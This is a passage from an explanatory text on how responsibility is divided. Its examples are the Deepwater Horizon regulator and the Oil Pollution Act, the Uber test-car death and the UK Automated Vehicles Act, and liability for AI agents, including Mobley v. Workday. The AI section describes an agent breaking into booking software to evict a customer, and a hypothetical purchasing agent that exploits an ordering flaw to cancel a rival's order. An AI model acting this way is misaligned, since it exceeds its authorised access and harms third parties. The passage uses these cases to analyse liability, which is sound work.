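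### What the regulator was meant to check

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, approved drilling plans and inspected offshore operations. The Coast Guard oversaw the rig as a vessel. Thompson pointed out that several agencies had some responsibility for oversight but none had authority over the whole.

MMS rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread, and they contained no detailed requirements for testing cement. One rule that did bear on the accident normally required companies to set the second plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to set it at about 3,300 feet, which meant removing more mud first. MMS could approve the change only if it was at least as safe as the normal method. After talking to BP, an official approved it in less than 90 minutes, and the National Commission could not establish what, if anything,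 he had done to compare the safety of the two methods.

MMS, the agency responsible for making offshore drilling safe, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the Commission as writing that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its safety duty. Bob Graham, co-chair of the Commission, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

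The conflict of interest was real, but it is hard to show how much it contributed to this blowout. MMS was also understaffed. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602. Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency after the spill, told Congress that it had had about 58 inspectors for more than 3,000 facilities and rigs in the Gulf, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* reported. Political pressure also came from outside the agency. In *Reform in Real Time*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan counted 41 congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified between 1996 and 2009. Only one gave regulation any significant attention, and it was mainly about another agency's rules for drilling on land. A regulator with no leases to sell might have argued harder for safety, but it would still have needed money and legal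 powers that neither Congress nor the White House was keen to provide.

### One party pays first

Once the spill began, it was much clearer who had to act. The Obama administration put Admiral Thad Allen in charge of the federal response as National Incident Commander, and BP had to pay for the clean-up and compensate the victims.

BP's duty to pay came from the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Under the Act, every spill has a "responsible party" that must pay whether or not it was at fault. For a ship this is the owner or operator, and for a well at sea it is whoever holds the lease or permit. A responsible party can avoid paying only by proving that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or the act of an outsider. Its contractors do not count as outsiders, so BP could not tell a fisherman who had lost his income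 to claim from Halliburton or Transocean instead.

People who have suffered a loss first take their claims to the responsible party, which must advertise how to file them. If it refuses a claim or does not settle it within 90 days, the claimant can sue or apply to a public fund financed mainly by a tax on oil. The fund can then recover the money from the responsible party. A responsible party that has paid may seek contributions from others who helped to cause the spill, a right known as recourse. The Act therefore leaves disputes over shares of fault until after victims are compensated. It also leaves victims free to sue other companies under other laws, unlike the channelling rules for nuclear accidents.

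In 2010 the Act limited a responsible party's liability for an offshore well spill to $75 million in damages plus the full cost of the clean-up. The limit does not apply if the party or one of its contractors was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. BP waived the limit and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. A small company could not have done that, and its victims would have depended much more on the public fund.

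The court did not apportion fault until September 2014, more than four years after BP began paying claims. Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP grossly negligent and the other two negligent.

These percentages did not determine who finally paid. BP had promised in its drilling contract to cover Transocean against pollution claims from the well, and in 2012 Barbier held BP to that promise for compensation, but not for punitive damages or government penalties. BP therefore had little recourse against Transocean, which had the second-largest share of the fault. It did recover about $5 billion in settlements with Anadarko and MOEX, two investors that together owned 35% of the lease and had not run the drilling. The arrangement gave victims someone to claim from quickly, but payment matched fault rather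 poorly.

The Act also did not prevent the accident. It had been in force for twenty years, so BP knew beforehand that it would be the responsible party for a spill from its well. BP could also instruct its contractors and demand their test results. But the BP engineers who decided how many centralizers to use had a schedule to keep and would never personally have to pay tens of billions of dollars, whereas the earlier worked example treated each company as a single decision-maker that weighs its whole expected loss. Making BP liable therefore left a problem of many hands inside the company.

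### Thompson's lesson

In his 2014 article, Thompson used the spill to develop his idea of design responsibility. He began with the individuals involved at Macondo, many of whom had the knowledge and authority to act differently and so met his 1980 criteria for holding people responsible. But punishing them would not fix the arrangements in which they had worked.

Thompson therefore wanted an independent body to investigate individual acts and structural defects separately. The misread pressure test involved both. The men on the rig could have avoided the error with better judgement, but neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test or had trained people to interpret it, and BP enforced no policy requiring them to call shore about confusing results. Investigating only the men would leave the next crew working under the same conditions, and investigators who looked only at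 procedures might miss that some people had enough information to stop. Thompson criticised the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for a "no fault" account that deliberately avoided judging individuals and blamed such things as a "failure of imagination". He argued that reformers could not tell which offices to redesign without knowing who had failed to do what.

Thompson thought that searching for whoever designed a defective structure would usually run into the problem of many hands again, because a structure grows out of many decisions over many years, and the people who noticed its defects often lacked the power to fix them. He proposed looking forward instead, by appointing named overseers to watch the structure and change it or recommend changes. If it failed again, everyone would know who had the duty to repair it, however many people had contributed to the failure. He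 wanted new offices for this, because adding a line to existing managers' job descriptions would not be enough.

Oversight can be horizontal or vertical. In a horizontal arrangement, bodies of equal rank have different tasks and none supervises the others. Thompson wanted to separate the promotion of drilling from its regulation. He also wanted to add a citizens' advisory council, because even honest experts on drilling tend to share the industry's outlook. An earlier federal panel had described such a council as having 10 to 20 members, including people who live near the site. Equal bodies may obstruct each other, so Thompson suggested regular joint meetings and a rule about which body prevails in a conflict.

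In a vertical arrangement, one body supervises another. This can duplicate work at each level and raises the question of who oversees the overseers. Thompson's example of a better version came from the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers. The US Senate approved a plan for an independent board to choose the agency for each new bond, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The board would have judged the agencies' performance without rating bonds itself, so it would not have repeated their work.

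Thompson admitted that he was proposing to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands. He answered that the new hands would only oversee, and would have no mission or interest that conflicted with oversight. This is a good answer to the excuse "it's not my job", since an overseer has no other job. It is a less convincing answer to the danger that existing checkers will relax once they know that someone else is watching. The proposal also works only if suitable people exist. Thompson later acknowledged that overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and that much of the best knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation.

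### Splitting the regulator

The US government carried out one part of this programme. In May 2010 the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the break-up of MMS, and by late 2011 three separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue had replaced it.

Carrigan concluded that the split was largely symbolic. The revenue staff had already worked separately, mostly in Colorado, and little changed for them except the name of their office. Leasing and safety were harder to separate, and a task force identified 49 points where the two new bureaus would depend on each other. The bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined them in 2012. A senior official said staff could "walk down the hall" to settle matters with colleagues in the other bureau.

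That review came less than a year after the separation, and it described how people worked, not how safe drilling had become. A later comparison of accident rates would not show whether the separation made drilling safer either, because the government introduced other reforms at about the same time that could also explain any improvement. It tightened the rules on well design and blowout preventer testing, and required companies to have safety management plans and submit them to audits. The separation may also have been too weak to test the idea. ENR reported that the National Commission's leading recommendation was a safety agency completely separate from the leasing side.

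There was also an argument for keeping the functions together. The government created MMS in 1982 partly because two older agencies had shared management of offshore drilling, and a congressional committee blamed that division for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Separating tasks removes a conflict of interest but creates another boundary where people can fail to pass on information.

In July 2026 the government reversed much of the split. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merged the leasing and safety bureaus and left the revenue office independent. The Department argued that the two bureaus had duplicated management and computer systems, that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remained in force, and that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to failures by companies and not to the organisation of MMS. The last point is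 only partly right, because the National Commission called poor management by the companies the most significant failure but also counted the lack of effective government oversight among the root causes.

Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger undid an important reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats in Congress had already asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Both bureaus had lost scores of staff before they merged (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). If safety later declined, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the merger was the cause, just as it would be hard to attribute any earlier improvement to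 the split.

The order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on safety and inspections. This makes a named official answerable for how the agency divides its work, as Thompson recommended, but that official is also in charge of leasing the seabed to oil companies.

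## The Uber test car crash, 2018: only the driver was convicted

The Oil Pollution Act had made BP responsible for paying for a spill long before the Macondo well blew out. Arizona had no comparable rule for companies testing self-driving cars when one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was at the wheel as a "safety driver", whose job was to take over if the software failed. Five years later she became the only person convicted over the death.

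### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected her shortly afterwards, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

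| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
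| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object that had never moved, although she was walking across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers, partly to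 prepare them for jaywalkers.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had set it to wait one second in case of a false alarm. Vasquez got no signal that the wait had begun. Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the wait only if that could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. By then, braking within the limits Uber had set could not prevent the collision. An alert then sounded, leaving Vasquez a fifth of a second to react.

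Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from Uber's system, but its records showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

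### How the driver became the last safeguard

The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, which Volvo had made possible. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found on a closed course that the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and was running the two systems together.

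Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a colleague who could have helped watch the road and would have noticed Vasquez watching television.

A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety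 management.

Each of these decisions had a technical or commercial reason, and each left the driver to catch whatever the missing safeguard would have caught. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, a weakness called automation complacency. Five checkers may each relax because of the others, but Uber had removed the other safeguards and relied on the driver, who was the most likely to become inattentive.

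### Light oversight from two governments

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. A test car does not fit this division well, because software does the driving while a person supervises. NHTSA had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited companies to report voluntarily on how they addressed them, but it did not evaluate the reports. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have it.

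Arizona required even less. As long as someone was in the car, a company needed no application or safety plan and only had to obey the rules for ordinary cars. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance for such tests before the crash either. In July 2018, it published guidance that companies testing above 25 mph should use two people or give a single driver enhanced training.

### What happened to each party

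The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised NHTSA for failing to lead. The NTSB can publish findings and recommend changes, but federal law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

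| Party | What it controlled | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | The brakes and steering, at any moment | Lost her job in 2018; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 |
| Uber | The software, the number of people in the car, the supervision of drivers | Settled with Herzberg's family; lost permission to test in Arizona; faced no criminal charge |
| Volvo | The car's own emergency braking, and whether Uber's system could switch it off | Helped Uber to run both systems together; the NTSB made no recommendation to it |
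| Arizona | Permission to test on its roads | The NTSB recommended an approval process; the state had not created one by November 2019 |
| NHTSA | Federal vehicle standards and guidance | The NTSB recommended that it make safety reports compulsory and evaluate them |
| City of Tempe | The road, including a brick pattern on the central strip that looked like a footpath | Replaced the bricks with rocks and added signs against crossing |

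The settlement came soon after the accident, according to Fortune (2019), but the criminal case took much longer. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to another county because it had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, 2019). On 4 March 2019 the second county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and did not mention Uber's managers. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety management.

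Clearing Uber ended the conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. That charge carried at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

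### Was she a moral crumple zone?

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that human operators can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails. Blame for an automated system's failure may fall on the person nearest to the accident, even though that person had only limited control over the system.

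Elish's main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored recurring clogs in the pipe system where the accident began. In 2009 the pilots of Air France flight 447 stalled their aircraft after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

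Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone concerns where blame goes when it is unclear who is responsible. Blame does not always fall on the operator. After the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, most of the blame fell on its manufacturer. The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. Soon after the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

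However, "limited control" poorly describes Vasquez's position. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas she had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. She meets both of Thompson's criteria, since her inattention was a cause of the death and she knew her duty and acted without compulsion. Automation complacency is only a partial excuse. It may have built up over 73 uneventful trips, but her phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not fade gradually over a long drive.

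The concept better describes how the blame stopped with Vasquez. She did not decide to remove the second person, switch off the Volvo's automatic braking or make the software wait a second before braking. Uber had good reason to expect lapses like hers, because it had caught 18 drivers using phones even though it rarely checked. Another driver in the same seat might well have looked away at the wrong moment too. This does not clear Vasquez, but it means that convicting her did little to make the next test safer. Uber made testing safer by bringing back the second person, installing a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and setting up a safety department.

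The case is also less of a many-hands problem than the list of parties suggests, because Uber made most of the decisions that mattered. It wrote the software, decided how many people sat in the car and supervised them. Individual accountability, which Bovens preferred, would have required investigators to find the managers who made those decisions. Arizona's testing rules did not require Uber to name a responsible manager in advance, whereas British rules require banks to do so for certain functions.

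### Britain's answer: an authorised self-driving entity

The British Parliament tried to settle in advance who answers for a self-driving car. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car must first pass a "self-driving test". To pass, it must have a feature that is designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. Under the safety principles behind the test, self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government's authorisation then specifies how to switch the feature on and off, where and in what circumstances it may operate, and whether someone must be in charge.

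Every authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", the organisation that put the car forward for approval. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them. The entity must ensure that the car continues to pass the test, so it has the main responsibility for how the car drives.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The immunity has limits:

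- If the car issues a timed demand to take over, the immunity ends when the time runs out, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.
- A user who tampers with the car's equipment to run the feature outside its authorised conditions has no immunity.
- The user still answers for unpaid tolls, for leaving the car parked illegally, and for being unfit or unqualified to drive.

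Under these rules, an alert a fifth of a second before impact could hardly shift the blame to the user, because her immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over has passed. But she has to prove that she was in charge rather than driving, and that no takeover period had expired. The evidence will usually be in the car's own recordings. Investigators in Tempe also relied heavily on data that Uber supplied.

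The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. According to the law firm CMS in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, insurers pay the victims under a 2018 law, and the government can issue a "redress notice" to a self-driving entity that has broken a requirement and caused loss. The provisions that protect the user do not make the company guilty of the driving offence instead.

These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law in 2024. According to a guide that Carrilho updated in September 2026 for the website Net Zero Compare, full implementation depends on further regulations, and the government is aiming for 2027. We therefore don't yet know how courts will apply the immunity.

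It would not have helped Vasquez, because only the user of an authorised car can claim it, and a prototype that needs constant supervision could not pass the self-driving test. But a company whose car does pass can no longer rely on the person in the seat as its last safeguard, except during a handover.

Naming one entity also leaves some responsibilities unclear. A carmaker may be the self-driving entity for a car whose software another firm wrote. It would then have to answer for code it may be unable to inspect or change unless its contract gives it that right. If the two firms form a partnership instead, they still have to decide who does what.

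Maintenance could also cause disputes. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing by the British transport safety group PACTS, states that the user-in-charge remains responsible for roadworthiness and maintenance. But a misaligned camera affects how the car drives. After a crash, the company could blame the owner for neglecting the camera, and the owner could reply that the car should have refused to drive itself. Few private owners could recalibrate their car's sensors, as Uber had done five days before the Tempe crash.

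Where nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator oversees everything other than the driving. Its staff may watch remotely and step in when a car gets stuck. The Act defines a user-in-charge as someone in the vehicle, so a remote worker cannot claim a user-in-charge's immunity. If a court decided that a remote worker had been driving, she would have less protection than a person behind the wheel, even though she might have seen the road only through a camera.

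## An AI agent built on one company's model and run in another's cloud

Uber wrote the software, staffed the car and supervised the driver, so investigators could put most of their questions to one company. Many AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by browsing websites, running code or making payments, depend on more than one company. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raised the question of who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud and the agent harms another company. An open model is one its developer has published for anyone to download, alter and run.

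Axios mentioned a small case from Australia in which a man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. Suppose something similar happens between companies. A wholesaler builds an agent on an open model and runs it on rented cloud computers to buy scarce electronic parts. The supplier has sold out, so the agent exploits a flaw in the supplier's ordering system and cancels a manufacturer's order to free up the parts. The manufacturer's factory stands idle for a week, which costs it $2 million.

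### Who knew, who could have prevented it and who can stop it

| Party | What it could know beforehand | What it could have done | What it can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the model sometimes breaks rules to reach a goal, if its tests revealed this | Train the model differently, publish the test results or hold back the release | Publish a warning and a better version, but not recall the copies |
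| Wholesaler (the deployer) | The agent's goal and the systems it could reach | Test the agent, limit its access, have a person approve unusual steps | Switch off the agent and hand over its logs |
| Host | Who rented the machines and perhaps that their traffic was odd | Check the customer, restrict connections | Shut down the machines |
| Supplier | Perhaps the flaw in its ordering system | Fix the flaw | Restore the order, if the parts are still there |

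All four meet Thompson's causal criterion, so the argument will be about their excuses. The wholesaler has the weakest excuse. It chose the goal and gave the agent its access, and because the model is open, it could test and retrain its own copy for as long as it liked. But a published model is a file of billions of numbers, and people can tell little from it about how the model will behave. A wholesaler with no AI specialists may have had little evidence except the developer's own test results.

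Because the developer published the model, it cannot cut off the wholesaler's access and may not know that the wholesaler exists. If the wholesaler retrained the model, the developer can also argue that the agent ran on a different model from the one it released, and a court would need to find out whether the retraining had weakened any safeguards.

### What the contracts say

Several large developers have released open models under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence. It provides the model "AS IS" and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". Contributors owe the user no damages unless the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A company that passes the model on may offer its own customers a warranty, but only if it indemnifies the original contributors against any claims that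 result from that warranty.

Cloud contracts often require the customer to protect the host as well. The Amazon Web Services customer agreement in force in 2024 required customers to indemnify Amazon against third-party claims about their use of the service. It generally limited Amazon's liability to what the customer had paid for the service in question over the previous 12 months.

Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that a large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. Providers can therefore disclaim liability for what happens through their services while keeping the right to change or withdraw them at will. The software companies that Nissenbaum criticised kept ownership while refusing liability.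 A company that sells access to a model over the internet also keeps day-to-day control, whereas the developer of an open model at least gives up control along with liability.

The manufacturer signed none of these contracts, so they don't stop it from suing anyone the law gives it a claim against. The contracts mostly determine who bears the cost afterwards. If a court ordered the host to pay the $2 million, the host could try to recover it from the wholesaler, much as Transocean relied on BP's promise after the Macondo spill. But an indemnity from a wholesaler with $200,000 in the bank is worth at most $200,000. A host that might have to pay victims would therefore have a reason to care whom it rents to, or at least whether they carry insurance.

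Courts can also disregard the labels a contract gives the parties. In European data protection law, a "controller" bears the main duties and a "processor" follows the controller's instructions. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers tend to call themselves processors in their terms even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that what a company actually does outweighs what the contract says, but someone has to sue or investigate before a court can apply that rule.

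### How far each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but not much beyond that. A useful risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and how a business will use it, and often no company knows both. The chain may also change from one task to the next, because the services the program calls depend on the data. In that case, the full list of contributors can be known only afterwards.

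*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a supplier may fail to warn the companies that rely on it. The supplier may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components are combined. A legal duty to disclose would help with secrecy but not with the other two. The purchasing agent could be an example of a combined risk, since a persistent model, broad access and a flawed ordering system might each have been fairly harmless alone.

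Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated firm that uses the AI, but also hold its suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud hosts, funded their research.

People inside these companies may not think of the whole system as their concern. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about the questions engineers are meant to consider under responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought these questions were beyond their power, abilities or responsibility, and belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. A sample of 27 is too small to show how common this attitude is. But the interviews suggest that building software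 from separate modules, which is good engineering practice, can give people a respectable reason to say these questions aren't their job.

Outsiders have trouble listing the companies involved. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model developers and ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents. The resulting map contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that seldom appear. These include investors, chip makers and public bodies, so the total does not measure how many organisations contribute to a typical product. The map is also less complete further from the large developers, and it omits private deals. It might help an investigator find which clouds offer a developer's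 model, but it would probably not include a wholesaler that downloaded the model without announcing it.

The right party to ask also depends on what the victim wants. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The manufacturer first needs someone to halt the agent, which the wholesaler or the host can do. Only the supplier can reinstate the order. Compensation requires a company with money, and the developer may be best placed to make the next version of the model less likely to hack. A law that only required one party to pay would leave the other three tasks unassigned unless that party could make the other parties do them.

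### What a host can see and what it should have to do

How much the host can observe depends on what it sells. If it only rents out machines, it sees little beyond billing and traffic, and may not know that the customer is running an AI model. But it can receive complaints from outsiders.

Many cloud companies also sell access to models they run themselves, including other developers' models. Requests to the model then pass through the host's software, which could search them for signs of misuse. When Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023, such services made few or no checks on who their customers were or what they intended. The same cloud company may also fill several roles in one chain, for example by supplying computers to the developer, a model to a second company and storage to a third. It could then hold records about several links without ever having combined them.

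In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Schneier (2026) describes an old legal distinction that may help here, between carriers such as phone companies, which are not liable for what their customers say, and publishers such as newspapers, which are liable for what they choose to print. In June 2026 a German court treated Google more like a publisher when it held the company liable for AI-written summaries in its search results, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves. A host that rents out only the machines resembles a carrier, but one that selects a model, runs it and sells it under its own brand looks less like one. The ruling is of limited help where companies share control, because Google had developed, hosted and deployed the system itself.

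Most proposed new duties concern knowing the customer. Banks must check who their clients are, and Cobbe and colleagues suggested that similar checks could help AI providers understand what their customers intend to do. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when foreigners used their computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model and to be able to shut down the computing those customers were using.

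Neither proposal was aimed at cases like the wholesaler's, in which a domestic company rents a modest amount of computing to run a model someone else trained. An identity check would have found a real business with a legitimate purpose. It would still have been useful after the event, when the supplier had only a network address and needed to know who was behind it.

A duty to respond to complaints would fit this case better. A host that has received a credible report of an attack from one of its machines can no longer claim not to know about it, and it can act within minutes. American law already places a similar duty on online platforms, which, Axios noted, have 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images published without consent. The host would have to judge quickly whether a complaint was genuine, since a competitor could send a false one to get a rival's systems shut down.

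Requiring hosts to watch everything their customers do is harder to justify. Most customers are harmless and have confidential data to protect, and surveillance would give more power to the few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on which many others already depend. A customer using an open model could also avoid the surveillance fairly easily by moving to a less strict host or buying its own machines.

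### Mobley v. Workday: can the victim sue the vendor?

A lawsuit over hiring software is testing whether a company in the middle of the chain is liable along with its customer. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected each time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

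The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, including "any agent" of an employer, and to employment agencies. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to proceed in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But it could be an employer's agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. It made no difference to her whether a person or a program carried out the task.

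At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knew its tool screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college and sold it to employers without telling them. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, Lin concluded, it appeared that nobody would be liable. This would not be a responsibility void by Thompson's criteria, since the vendor acted knowingly and freely, but no forum would have the power to hold it to account. Lin read the word "agent" as Congress's way of providing such a forum.

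Her reasoning may not extend much further up the chain, because it depends on the employer having delegated one of its own traditional functions to the vendor. An employer does not delegate hiring to the cloud company that stores the vendor's data, or to the developer of an open model inside the vendor's product. Her reasoning also depends on the wording of discrimination laws, so it would not directly help the manufacturer.

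The vendor's liability does not replace the employer's. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that lawyers and the federal employment regulator regard employers as responsible for checking the tools they buy. According to the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin also held in June 2026 that Workday's liability under California's discrimination law would be direct and would not depend on whether its customers were liable. An applicant therefore does not have to prove a case against each employer before holding the vendor liable.

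These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. She thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

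On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday relies heavily on the number of parties involved. Two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and each employer decided whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday argues that recruiters made the decisions and that the court would have to examine its role job by job. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group.

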